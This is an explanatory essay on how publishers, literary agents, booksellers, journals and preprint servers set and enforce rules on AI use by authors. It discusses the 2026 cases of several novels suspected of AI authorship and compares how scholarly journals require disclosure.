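The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* explains that undisclosed AI text can break the promise that a work is original, because "original" in a publishing contract, as in copyright law, means that a human author created the work. The publisher may then be able to end the entire agreement. Adopting AI-generated characters wholesale may also break the promise. The Guild advises authors to make sure their contract mentions any AI use.

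The Guild represents authors, so it has little reason to exaggerate their obligations. But the warranty is a poor guide to what they may do. Many have probably read "original" as a promise not to copy other people, and a novelist can't tell from the word whether she may have Claude tidy her dialogue.

Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that Penguin Random House, the largest American trade publisher, requires "original" work in its contracts and has trained its editors to "set parameters around A.I. use for authors and illustrators". In a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, an executive at one of the five biggest publishers says the company chose not to add AI terms to its contracts because the technology was changing quickly and norms differed between imprints and editors. An editor can adapt her advice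 to a cookbook or a thriller, which is hard to do in a standard contract. But if the book later comes under suspicion, the author may have no written record of what the editor allowed.

Hachette requires submissions to be original and asks authors to disclose any use of AI in the writing process, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette Book Group's *Author AI FAQ* (2025) separates "operational" uses of AI, which the company wants to try, from "creative" ones. Hachette UK's *Our Position on AI* defines creative uses as those that replace the creative work of a human author, designer, illustrator, translator or photographer, and opposes them as "machine creativity". Hachette Book Group concedes that the line is hard to draw. It lists generating short marketing texts among its own uses of AI, though copywriters might consider that creative work.

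Editing is even harder to classify. RealClearBooks' *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI* (2026) says that Hachette negotiated with Alighieria, an AI editing company, about using its correction tools in production. A co-founder of Alighieria confirmed only that the two companies were in communication. If Hachette did adopt such tools, its staff could add AI-generated wording to a manuscript whose author had promised it contained none.

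Bloomsbury's *AI Policy for Authors and Illustrators* (2025) is much more specific. Authors may use AI for research and brainstorming, and for editing if the AI system is private. They may not submit AI-generated text, translations or images, or enter any part of their work into a publicly accessible AI system. They must also disclose AI use, with some exceptions. A novelist could therefore check a chapter's commas with a private AI system but not with the free version of ChatGPT. This condition, like the one at The New York Times, probably has more to do with confidentiality than with who worded the text. The policy doesn't specify how much a private system may edit before the result counts as AI-generated.

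Some contracts ban AI, and the ban can apply to the publisher's side as well. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that the fantasy publisher Tor withdrew the cover of Andrews's *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* after confirming that the art involved generative AI. Both the author's contract and the artist's prohibited it. Two artists had first drawn attention to the art in Instagram comments. Andrews now plans to request the project files for all commissioned art.

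### What agents ask

Most large publishers buy fiction through literary agents, so an author has to satisfy an agent's rules first. The British agency Andrew Nurnberg Associates prohibits its clients, in their agreement, from using AI to create a work, except for background research. To Vima reports that some other agents avoid the question and hope it never comes up, while others refuse to represent anyone who uses AI, even for research.

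In *The $2.5 Million Question*, the agent Niumata takes a position between these. She won't represent fiction that AI wrote, even partly, or prose that a writer ran through a model to "punch up", but she doesn't object to grammar tools, research or talking through a plot problem with a chatbot. She wants every agent to state a position before a scandal forces them to. A writer who brainstorms with Claude could then avoid the agents who would reject her for it.

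Writers who are honest about using AI can lose a chance at representation. Emma Dries, an agent at Triangle House Literary, told the Journal that she had turned down a nonfiction writer whose work excited her because the writer admitted using AI frequently, though only for inspiration. The writer already had several other offers of representation, and Dries doubted that those agents would ever ask about AI.

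Publishers who do ask have trouble getting honest answers. Warner, in *Book Publishing Doesn’t Know What It Thinks About AI*, says that people ignore the disclosure question in She Writes Press's submissions process or answer it falsely. She concedes that this is probably because a publisher that hears the truth won't publish the work. Asking therefore penalises honest authors, much as the Nebula rule does. The novelist Coral Hart openly advises authors who use AI not to disclose it, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

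### Amazon's reporting rule

Amazon's self-publishing service, KDP, has required authors to report AI-generated content since 6 September 2023, according to The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*. Authors must report it when they publish a new book or republish an edited one. The rule covers text, images and translations, according to Publishers Lunch. Authors don't have to report AI-assisted content, which includes work they used AI to brainstorm or correct.

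The report goes to Amazon, and buyers apparently don't see it. Self Pub Hub's *KDP AI Rules 2026*, a guide for self-publishing authors, says there is no public badge yet. If so, the rule gives Amazon information it could use to manage its shop, but doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote a novel. Authors also risk less by being honest with Amazon than with a traditional publisher, because Amazon lets them sell books they report as AI-generated.

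Amazon holds authors responsible for verifying that AI-generated and AI-assisted content complies with its guidelines, including on intellectual property. It also prohibits misleading descriptions and content that typically disappoints customers. A book full of invented facts could break these rules even if the author reported every AI-generated sentence.

Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, ran thousands of self-published Amazon titles through the AI detector Pangram. About 20% of the ebooks in his data had "substantial" AI assistance. We can't tell from this how many authors broke Amazon's rule, because some may have reported the AI assistance.

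Other shops are stricter, at least in principle. Barnes & Noble removes books from its online store that it discovers are AI-generated. Its chief executive, James Daunt, drew criticism in May 2026 for saying that if customers wanted AI books, "then we will stock them". He later told the Journal that the chain goes to great lengths not to sell them at the moment. Removing the AI books it discovers is much easier than ensuring it sells only human work, since no bookseller can read its whole catalogue. Without a public label, Barnes & Noble also has no easy way to learn what authors have told Amazon.

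### Ingram removes a book about AI

Ingram distributes books from many publishers and self-published authors to shops and libraries. It can remove a title from distribution by issuing what it calls a Catalog Integrity Notice. It removed *The AI Revolution in Book Publishing*, a guide by the industry consultant Thad McIlroy, this way shortly after he submitted it.

McIlroy told Publishers Weekly that about 1% of the book involved AI. One section presents a conversation with Claude, and another shows how he used ChatGPT to write image descriptions for people with visual impairments. He guessed that Ingram's filters had mistaken the whole book for an AI-generated one. Ingram doesn't seem to have explained publicly what triggered the notice.

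An Ingram employee contacted McIlroy almost as soon as he complained on social media, and the company lifted the restriction in time for publication day. McIlroy is a contributing editor at Publishers Weekly, so his complaints attract more attention than most. He wondered how many other authors might face the same problem and whether Ingram's appeal process was robust enough.

The book also shows that the amount of AI text reveals little on its own. McIlroy wrote about Claude and quoted it, which even Ars Technica's strict policy allows. He also used AI to translate the book into 31 languages, and checked the results by sampling them and having AI translate them back. Amazon's rule would require him to report the translations, although nobody would call the English book AI-generated.

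### Five novels under suspicion

The main accusations against novelists in 2026 differed in what evidence people had and in who made the decision.

| Novel | Source of the suspicion | Author's reply | Decision and stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia Ballard, *Shy Girl* (March) | Readers online, then evidence from The New York Times | Denies using AI; says an acquaintance used it while editing the book | Hachette cancelled the US edition and stopped UK sales after reviewing the text, citing its commitment to original expression |
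| H.M. Wolfe, *Daggermouth* (July) | Chakrabarty's Pangram scan and an article in The Atlantic | Denies using generative AI | Simon & Schuster kept the book, saying Wolfe wrote it |
| Jerry Falade, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* (July) | An editor's questions about the manuscript | Denies writing it with AI; says he used AI only for research | His agents withdrew it because they could no longer authenticate how it had developed |
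| Thélyson Orélien, *C'était ça ou mourir* (September to November) | A Pangram result on X, then traces in the novel's files | Denied using AI in the novel; later said he had used it for research | Boréal dropped him, saying AI had played a part in the writing despite his assurances; Rowohlt cancelled the German edition over undisclosed AI use |
| Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, *Wild Horse Country* (November) | A British publisher's Pangram scan | Denies using an LLM; says she used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting | Her agent withdrew it, citing a "significant question-mark" over the novel |

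### Hachette and Boréal: a finding of AI use

Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Readers on Reddit and in a three-hour YouTube video then pointed to passages they thought were written by AI. Hachette published the book in Britain that autumn, where it sold about 1,800 print copies, and planned an American edition for the following spring.

In March 2026 The New York Times approached Hachette with evidence that the novel *Shy Girl* appeared to be AI-generated. According to the Authors Guild, Hachette announced later that day that it was cancelling the book after "a thorough and lengthy review of the text". The Washington Times reports that Hachette made the decision a day after The New York Times approached it. *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026) reports that Hachette told Publishers Lunch its Orbit imprint had decided before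 the New York Times article appeared. If the review was lengthy, it must have started before The New York Times got in touch. McIlroy, who blogged about the case, found it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette had known about the online discussions, since online attention is the main reason publishers buy self-published books.

Of these decisions, Hachette's withdrawal of *Shy Girl* comes closest to an announced finding of AI text, but the public knows of the finding only second-hand. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*, citing the Times, says that Hachette concluded that AI had generated large portions of the book. In its own statement, Hachette spoke only of protecting "original creative expression and storytelling". University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) points out that some people will see the withdrawal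 as proof, even if it reflects only uncertainty.

Ballard says she did not use AI to write the novel, and that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version used it without her knowledge. If that is true, the manuscript could still have contained more AI text than the warranty allows, but she could not have known to disclose it. Publishers may also miss such text in their own editing, because American publishers rarely overhaul the self-published titles they acquire, as the novelist Lincoln Michel noted, according to Mugglehead's *Major publisher Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl over AI allegations*.

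The Guild asked what Hachette's review had involved and whether Ballard had been able to respond to it. McIlroy wrote that Hachette "threw Mia Ballard under the bus". A publisher may have good reasons to keep details private when an author is threatening legal action, but other authors can't learn from this decision how much AI editing, or what kind, would get their contracts cancelled.

Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer published by Boréal in Quebec, won a major French award, the Prix du Roman Fnac, for his first novel, according to Nwafor's *I didn’t use AI to write my novel* (2026). In September a pseudonymous account on X posted a Pangram result that rated the book 100% AI-generated. Orélien denied it and said he had drafted the novel in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The Prix Goncourt nevertheless dropped the book from its long list, according to Entangled Text's *Prize-winning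 French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026). A draft from 2019 would be good evidence that the story was his, though he could still have revised it with an LLM later.

On 14 October Boréal was still standing by its decision to sell the novel. Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale amid* (2026) reports that by then Orélien had admitted plagiarising passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece. Neither was part of the novel, but the admission must have made it harder for him to rely on his word. Within days he had stopped compiling evidence that he had not used AI, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). This does not show that he used AI, since a writer under attack for a month might give up for other reasons.

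Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien on 21 October. It said that new evidence pointed to AI use in the novel's "writing process", although he had assured it several times that he had never used AI. La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) reports that Boréal would not reprint the novel or publish anything else by him. The publisher had gathered all the working versions and commissioned an outside analysis. Nacer's *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026) explains that the analysis found traces of AI tags in the metadata, the information that a file stores about itself. Also on 21 October, Orélien said that he had used AI for "research", according to Bossa's *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* (2026).

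Many headlines went further than the evidence Boréal described. Euronews' *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026) announced that AI had been used to write the novel. Boréal said it could not establish exactly how AI was used and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026). Tags in a file may show that an AI program produced or handled something in it, but not necessarily which sentences. An author who pasted in research notes from a chatbot might leave similar traces.

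Boréal's stronger argument is probably that Orélien gave it an assurance. A publisher that has defended an author for weeks has reason to feel misled if he told it he never used AI and then says he used even a little. Orélien could reply that research isn't part of creating a novel, and many rules would support him, including Bloomsbury's and the Nurnberg agency's clause. Publishers therefore have good reason to ask about research, editing and drafting separately, because "did you use AI?" can lead to a short answer that turns out to be false.

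Entangled Text reports that Rowohlt cancelled the German edition, planned for spring 2027, over undisclosed use of generative AI. The publisher said that such use undermines authorship. This leaves open whether Rowohlt would have taken the novel if Orélien had disclosed his research at the start.

### Agents who could not verify a manuscript

Falade is a graduate student at Southern Methodist University in Texas. Fourteen publishers bid for his crime novel, and Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, won with a two-book offer. The deal was reportedly worth between $2 million and $4 million.

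Niumata describes what happened next, though she was not involved. About three weeks into the submissions process, an editor noticed overly symmetrical comparisons and a flatness unusual in a first novel. Falade's agents at Europa Content talked to him at length and believed him when he denied using AI. The agents say his account changed at a meeting on 29 July. They withdrew the book the same day and stopped representing him.

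Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* quotes an email sent to publishers about Falade's book. The senders wrote that they could no longer "authenticate" how he had developed it from start to finish. They had trusted his reassurance that he wrote it without using AI "as a resource in the writing or editorial process", but could no longer substantiate that. They did not say in the email that AI had written any of the book.

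Falade says he is completely innocent. He told the Journal that he had used AI to research parts of the novel but not to write it, and he says he has time-stamped drafts and dated messages showing how it developed. He says nobody asked him about AI use, while the agents say they vetted the manuscript with him. Falade feared that someone had run the book through faulty detection software, but his agent Marc Gerald denied this, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*. Gerald said Falade had given conflicting answers about his AI use.

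The public can't judge this without knowing what the answers were. A writer who first says he didn't use AI, meaning for the prose, and later mentions using it for research has told the truth both times, but an anxious agent might hear a contradiction. The change may also have been much more serious. Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents gave up the book, because a 15% commission would have been worth at least $300,000. This suggests their doubts were real. But agents also depend on editors trusting the manuscripts they send, and a scandal after publication could cost them more than one commission. They therefore had reason to withdraw even over doubts that wouldn't count as proof in court.

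Plagiarism Today advises other authors to write in software that records a document's history and to keep every note and draft. Mertens had done much of this. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, withdrew the novel, *Wild Horse Country*, even though she had received eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans.

The publishing commentator Kathleen Schmidt shared O'Keefe's letter to colleagues, which the journalist Jeff Sneider had reprinted in full. O'Keefe writes that she asked Mertens about AI before signing her, and that Mertens categorically denied using it. O'Keefe also ran portions of the novel through AI detectors from Grammarly and Winston, and both rated them as human. She later learned that a British publisher had a "very concerning result" from Pangram Pro, and wrote the letter the same day, suspending all deals and promising to unwind those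 already agreed. The deals reportedly included a two-book offer from Ullstein in Germany and offers in the Netherlands and Italy, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026).

O'Keefe treats the scan partly as evidence, writing that Pangram's result contradicts Mertens's account, and partly as a source of doubt, writing that she is acting "out of an abundance of caution". Schmidt wondered why Pangram had flagged the novel when two other detectors had not. They may have examined different passages, since O'Keefe had tested only portions. Whichever detector is most reliable, the three conflicting results were a good reason to wait a few days while someone compared the drafts. Boréal took about a month to look into Orélien's files.

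It is also unclear which rule Mertens allegedly broke. She told O'Keefe that she had used Grammarly's punctuation, grammar and formatting tools. The agency's clause allows only background research, so a strict reading may prohibit even that. The letter doesn't accuse her of breaching the contract in this way, but O'Keefe says she can't represent work that is AI-generated "or enhanced", and a grammar tool arguably enhances a text. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Mertens has since issued a statement saying she wrote the book herself and has drafts, handwritten notes and research to demonstrate it.

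### Why Simon & Schuster kept *Daggermouth*

Wolfe's dystopian romance was a self-published bestseller before Simon & Schuster bought it in a seven-figure, two-book deal. On 27 July 2026 The Atlantic reported that the novel had hallmarks of AI use, citing Chakrabarty's study. According to Holloway's *A Tale of Two Seven-Figure Deals*, the study estimated that as much as 60% of the text might be AI-generated. The hardcover came out on 28 July.

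Wolfe denies the allegation. In a statement her lawyer sent to The Atlantic, she said she had been outspoken in opposing generative AI and didn't believe it belonged in the writing process. Simon & Schuster said nobody should draw conclusions about an author's work from detectors that have produced false positives. It added, "H.M. Wolfe wrote 'Daggermouth,' and we stand behind her and her work."

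One publisher refused to act on a Pangram result four months before another publisher's Pangram result ended the sale of *Wild Horse Country*. Simon & Schuster's position protects authors from a mistaken scan, but its statement didn't mention examining any other evidence, such as drafts. Chakrabarty suspects a commercial motive and asked why the company would drop a book that people already liked. Warner points out that a publication is very hard to undo once the print run is in the warehouse and the preorders have shipped.

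Publishers do seem to cancel books when doing so costs them little. Minotaur did not plan to publish Falade's novel until 2028, and Mertens's was still on submission in several countries. Hachette had sold few copies of *Shy Girl* in Britain and hadn't yet released it in America. Orélien's novel is a partial exception, because Boréal dropped a prizewinner that was already in shops. But Boréal announced only that it would not reprint the book, which is cheaper than recalling it, and sales had already slowed. This doesn't show that any publisher put money before evidence, but it does suggest that an author is safest once her book is on sale and doing well, whether or not she used AI.

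### Are Black authors under more suspicion?

Falade calls the accusations against him racially motivated. In a statement to The Guardian, quoted by Katsha in *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026), he said that three Black authors had received major deals in 2026 and that all three deals were then cancelled or disrupted over suspicions about AI. He said people assume that when a Black writer's work attracts significant attention, it "could not possibly be their own". He added that popular white writers who have talked publicly about using AI are "still doing fine".

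He did not name the other two authors. Warner counts Ballard, Wolfe and Falade as the three writers of colour, and says the industry must answer the criticism because it has a long-standing problem with race. She notes that Wolfe's publisher stood by her, which complicates the argument. But she thinks that without agreed rules, decisions depend on impulse and the results will be "definitely biased". Niumata says the charge deserves serious attention and shouldn't be dismissed as a convenient defence. Neither Gerald nor Minotaur responded to KERA's request for comment.

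Three cases are too few to show a pattern, and there are other possible explanations. All three books are genre fiction, whose enormous online readership scrutinises new titles closely, as Warner observes. The white writers Falade mentions had disclosed their AI use, so publishers had less reason to feel deceived. But bias could easily enter earlier, when an editor decides that a manuscript sounds wrong or a stranger chooses which novel to scan. Measuring that would require a record of which books people checked and cleared, and nobody seems to keep one. If a publisher gave every manuscript the same check, unequal treatment would at least be easier to see.

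### Rosenbaum's invented quotations

In May 2026 The New York Times found AI-hallucinated quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's nonfiction book *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality*, including one attributed to Lisa Feldman Barrett, a professor at Northeastern University. Rosenbaum said he had used ChatGPT and Claude "during the research, writing and editing process", according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing’s AI panic is here* (2026). He took full responsibility for the errors and was working to correct them in future editions.

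He had also said in the book's acknowledgments that he used LLMs. Rosenbaum therefore admitted more AI use than any of the five novelists, yet the plan was to correct his book, not withdraw it. The difference makes some sense, because a false quotation is a specific error that the publisher, an imprint of BenBella Books, can remove, and anyone can check it by asking the person quoted. No correction will settle a suspicion about who worded a novel, which affects every page.

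Readers have the most to lose, as with the false Poilievre quotation in The New York Times, because someone who relied on Rosenbaum's book may repeat things that Barrett never said. Rosenbaum's disclosure didn't prevent this, because he told readers that he had used AI but not which quotations he had failed to check. Nonfiction publishers need a rule on checking sources as well as one on disclosure.

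### Threatened lawsuits

Several of the authors have involved lawyers, but by early December 2026 there were no public reports of any of them filing a lawsuit. Ballard said in March that she was pursuing legal action and so couldn't explain in detail how her editor had used AI. Falade has retained a lawyer and still hopes to publish his novel. Mertens is taking legal advice, according to Entangled Text.

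A case against a publisher could test whether "original" in a warranty means what the Authors Guild says it means, and how good the evidence must be before a publisher can cancel. A case against an agent would be different, because an agent can stop representing a writer without accusing her of anything. A carefully worded email saying that the agent can't authenticate a manuscript may be hard to challenge, even if the author wrote every word.

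Mugglehead says that Ballard's legal action is against the person who edited her book, not Hachette. The outcome would depend on what the editor did to the text, so the dispute might give the public a clearer account of how *Shy Girl* was written than Hachette has.

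## What do scholarly journals and preprint servers require?

Scholarly journals ask authors about AI more directly than most book publishers do. Nearly all refuse to list an AI system as an author, and most accept some AI use if the author discloses it. They disagree about whether authors must disclose language polishing and how much of the thinking an AI may do. Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, have few moderators to handle a fast-growing number of papers, and since late 2025 they have added limits of their own.

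### Why an AI system can't be an author

By mid-January 2023, at least four papers and preprints had listed ChatGPT as an author. On 24 January *Nature* announced that it would not accept an LLM as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and an LLM can't be. Researchers who used one had to document this in the methods or acknowledgements. Two days later Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, banned AI-generated text altogether and said the journal would treat a breach as scientific misconduct, like plagiarism.

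The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) followed in February. In its statement, which a Ukrainian journal reprints as its own *Generative AI Policy*, COPE explains that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper. Nor can the tool declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements, because it isn't a legal entity. In May the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations thousands of medical journals follow, took the same position.

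*Science* lifted its ban that November. It allowed authors to use AI-generated text if they mentioned it in the cover letter and acknowledgements, and gave the tool, its version and the full prompt in the methods section. The leading journals have since broadly agreed that human authors are responsible for everything in a paper, including an LLM's mistakes, and must tell the journal how they used the LLM.

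De Gruyter Brill's *AI-Policy for Authors* rules out AI-generated papers, primarily because AI tools can't take responsibility for them. That is a good reason not to list Claude as an author, but a weaker reason to refuse AI-generated text, because a historian could take responsibility for such a paper, as people do for ghostwritten books. A publisher who still wants to refuse it needs another reason, such as that the historian would get credit for work she didn't do.

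Excluding AI from the author list can make that problem worse. If an LLM contributes as much as a human co-author would, the paper still names only the humans. A detailed disclosure would correct the record, but Goldberg, Freeman and colleagues (2026), writing as editors of *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, argue in *On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Publishing* that acknowledging AI use doesn't address deeper concerns about intellectual ownership and scientific integrity.

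In a joint statement called "Intellectual Authorship over Artificial Intelligence" (IA over AI), 35 international relations journals and a book series commit to valuing human intellectual labour over AI in what they publish. The editors of *Cooperation and Conflict* and *Security Dialogue* started the initiative in the summer of 2026. Each journal still sets its own AI policy, so an author can't tell from a journal's signature alone whether she may use an LLM to outline her article.

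### What authors must disclose, and where

Two of the largest academic publishers updated their rules on the same day, 10 September 2026. According to *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* (2026), the company now looks at how an author used AI and the risk involved, not only whether the author used it. It considers improving language and cleaning data to be limited risks. Suggesting methods or helping to interpret results requires more oversight and transparency. The company still forbids using AI to generate a paper's conclusions.

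It may be hard to tell interpretation from conclusions. Suppose a biologist asks an LLM what her results might mean, tests one convincing answer against her data and writes it up. The conclusion came from the LLM, but she judged whether it was right. Springer Nature objects to AI replacing "accountable human judgement", so she has probably complied, though she probably wouldn't have if she had copied the answer without testing it.

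Oxford University Press (OUP) asks book and article authors to disclose any "significant" use of AI and to verify AI-generated content. OUP changed its guidelines after a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about what to disclose (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). The word "significant" won't help researchers much without examples like those Stanford Law Review gives.

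Journals also differ on where authors should disclose AI use. Since 2024 the ICMJE has asked for disclosure in both the cover letter and the paper itself, with writing help described in the acknowledgements and AI data analysis in the methods. This puts the uses most likely to affect the results where other scientists will look for them. Elsevier wants a separate statement before the reference list and supplies a template, in which the author names the tool and her reason for using it, then confirms that she reviewed and edited the output and takes full responsibility. She doesn't have to say how much of the text the tool changed, so "to improve readability" could describe changes to ten words or to most of the paper.

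For some years, PLOS, a non-profit publisher of science journals, has asked authors to name any AI tool they use and explain how they used it and checked its output. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) introduced a revision on 2 December meant to make disclosure clearer. Amsterdam University Press's *AI Policy* also requires the date of use, which is helpful because the same chatbot may run on a different model a few months later.

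The University of Toronto Faculty of Law Review won't consider a submission without a completed AI disclosure form. An author who has filled in the form will find it harder to say that she forgot to disclose her use of AI, or didn't know the rule, than one who was only expected to mention it in her acknowledgements.

### Does polishing count?

Suppose a chemist writes a paper in English, her second language, and asks Claude to improve the English throughout. The experiments and conclusions are hers, but Claude has reworded many of the sentences.

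The *AI Policy* of *In the Library with the Lead Pipe*, a journal for librarians, excludes anything that generative AI produced or edited, including translations. Authors must say at submission whether they used AI to draft or edit the manuscript, and the journal won't review it if they did. They can answer "no" if they used an LLM only to brainstorm or outline. An LLM may therefore suggest an article's structure but not correct its English. This makes sense if the journal mainly cares about wording, but less if it wants to know whose ideas it is publishing.

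Amsterdam University Press would accept the chemist's AI polishing if she disclosed it. It requires disclosure even of proofreading and brainstorming. Elsevier's rule depends on how much the text changed. *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?* requires disclosure when a tool makes substantive changes to sentence structure or reorganises a substantial part of the text. It covers Elsevier's preprint server and follows the publisher's journal policy. Under this rule, the chemist would probably have to disclose her use, while a colleague who only had an LLM correct his spelling would not.

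Other publishers are less strict. John Benjamins' *AI Policy* exempts a category of AI use from disclosure. Springer Nature's previous policy exempted AI-assisted copy-editing. Its new one calls for "appropriate declarations" but treats language improvement as a limited risk. Goettingen Journal of International Law's *We've Updated Our Article Guidelines* (2025) allows AI for language editing and outlining but not for drafting any substantive content.

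The chemist therefore needs to know which journal she is writing for before she uses Claude. Authors often don't know where a paper will end up, because they send it to another journal if it is rejected, and that journal may ask about things they did a year earlier. Recording every use from the start is safest, but it is tedious for someone who only wants her prepositions and articles corrected.

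Supporters of leniency argue that polishing text with AI resembles help that authors have always had. Goldberg and colleagues compare it to help from an editor, and consider translation especially valuable to medical scientists who don't write in their native language. A strict rule hurts these authors the most. Many also fear that AI detectors will flag their papers, which gives them another reason to worry about the consequences of disclosure.

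Requiring disclosure of light polishing adds little protection against the problem it is meant to address, which is that polishing can change the meaning. If an LLM turns "may reduce" into "reduces", the claim becomes stronger than the chemist's data support, but readers can't tell from a line in the acknowledgements which verb the LLM changed. Only the chemist can catch the mistake, by comparing the two versions, and every journal already holds her responsible for doing so.

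### The European Journal of International Law's test

The *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) adopted a policy in July 2026 that limits how much an AI may contribute to an article's thinking. The policy is stricter than the general rule of OUP, which publishes the journal. An article must contain a significant intellectual contribution, and the named authors' part in it must "clearly" outweigh the AI's. Authors fail this test if a human who had contributed what the AI did would count as a co-author. Editors judge this by best practice on authorship among legal scholars.

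This test would probably allow the chemist's use of AI if she were a lawyer, because people who correct someone's English rarely become co-authors. The editors who introduced the policy, Sarah Nouwen and Michael Waibel, say in the first sentence of their own editorial that they used a grammar checker on it (reproduced in EJIL: Talk!'s *Michael Waibel*). Someone who rewrote an LLM's argument entirely in her own words would be more likely to fail the test, although a detector would find nothing. The policy comes closer than most to basing its rules on who did the intellectual work.

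In *Generating the New World* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Akira Kato doubts that legal scholars' practice on crediting human research assistants is clear enough to apply. They don't agree on when an assistant deserves co-authorship and when thanks are enough. Even collecting literature requires judgement about what is relevant. Joseph Weiler, a legal scholar, has advised academics to discuss co-authorship with their assistants from the beginning, and Kato takes this to mean that an outsider can't easily decide the question afterwards.

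Kato also notes that the policy uses "intellectual contribution" for authors but only "contribution" for AI. If the two differ in kind, it is hard to see how one can outweigh the other. He worries that an unclear limit, combined with compulsory disclosure and possibly severe sanctions, will discourage useful work with AI, especially if other journals copy a prominent journal's policy.

Another contributor to the journal's blog, Niccolò Ridi, called the policy "carefully worded and wisely narrow", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Artificial Intelligence*. The policy may be easy enough to apply to extreme uses of an LLM, such as when an author admits that it supplied both the thesis and the argument. Kato's objection matters more for the large middle group, where an author supplies a question, an LLM finds most of the cases, and the two discuss what the cases mean. An editor could ask a human co-author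 about such an exchange, but with an LLM has only the author's account and no established way to weigh it.

### When an editor suspects undisclosed AI

In August 2023 the journal *Physica Scripta* published a mathematics paper containing the words "Regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. The words had stayed in the paper through peer review and typesetting. The authors admitted using ChatGPT to help draft the paper, and the publisher decided to retract it because they had not declared this at submission. If they had deleted the words, their use of ChatGPT would have been much harder to detect. Most suspicions of undeclared AI use rest on weaker evidence.

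In 2025, Zhou and Soulière, who work in scholarly publishing and advise COPE or sit on its council, recommended a procedure for cases where an editor suspects AI use but can't prove it. The editor should first write to the authors in a neutral tone, mention the features consistent with AI and ask whether they used any. The editor shouldn't reject a paper on suspicion alone, but may do so if the authors can't answer the concerns. Evidence of research misconduct may justify contacting the authors' university. Zhou and Soulière suggest treating a detector's result as a hint that calls for other checks, such as whether the references exist.

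Letting authors explain before anyone announces a decision is fairer than what happened to several of the novelists, but it is also slower. An editor with three doubtful papers a month can write a careful letter about each, while a volunteer at a preprint server may have dozens of papers waiting.

### SocArXiv stops accepting almost everything

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, used to apply only a minimal quality standard. In November 2025 it stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Philip Cohen, says this eased the pressure on moderators and gave them time to write a policy. The pause was based on a paper's topic, so SocArXiv also turned away people who had written about AI without using it.

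SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (8 March 2026) lets authors use AI for translation, copy-editing and data analysis if they disclose it. They may also use it to search literature and organise ideas when the paper reports original research. They must disclose even the use of dictation software. Authors may not use generated text verbatim, simulate human subjects with an LLM or "interview" one as if it were a person.

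The permission to translate is hard to reconcile with the ban on verbatim text, because an LLM generates every word of a translation. SocArXiv sensibly lets moderators ask for the original, which an author who wrote her paper in Portuguese, for example, can send.

The moderators may reject a paper for an implausible disclosure as well as a missing one, so an author can't protect a generated paper by claiming that an LLM only copy-edited it. They look for warning signs, including grand theories with fanciful equations, empirical research that seems invented, and papers in many short sections with bullet points. Short sections and bullet points are weak evidence, since some careful people write that way, but the moderators can put a doubtful paper on hold and look at other papers first.

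SocArXiv also refuses superficial theory papers and literature overviews that contribute nothing, whether or not AI wrote them. Moderators can reject such a paper without establishing that an LLM produced it, which avoids an argument with the author. Someone who wrote such an overview without AI can no longer post it there, though she can appeal.

The policy allows authors to be banned for fraud, plagiarism, misrepresentation or repeated violations, but doesn't say how long a ban lasts. Its writers "do not promise an algorithmically pure implementation", so two moderators may well decide similar cases differently. engrXiv's *AI Policy* adapts the same rules for engineering. Another server, aiXiv, accepts AI-written research.

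### How arXiv has limited submissions

arXiv is the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so they took eight years to double. They almost doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, adds that the last of these months produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

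The first new limit, in autumn 2025, applied to review articles and position papers in computer science. A review article summarises other people's research, which an LLM can do without running an experiment. According to The Decoder, authors must now show that a journal or conference has accepted the article after peer review, or arXiv will probably reject it. Moderators can check a letter of acceptance much faster than they can determine who wrote a 40-page article.

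arXiv gave the amount of AI-generated text in these articles as a reason but published no figures. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested the claim with two detection methods. LLM-generated text was indeed more common in review papers than in others. But there were almost six times as many LLM-generated papers that were not reviews, because reviews are a small part of what arXiv receives. The rule therefore leaves most AI-generated papers alone, and it could remove half the papers in one field, Computers and Society. It is easier to defend as a way of saving moderators' time on papers that report no new results.

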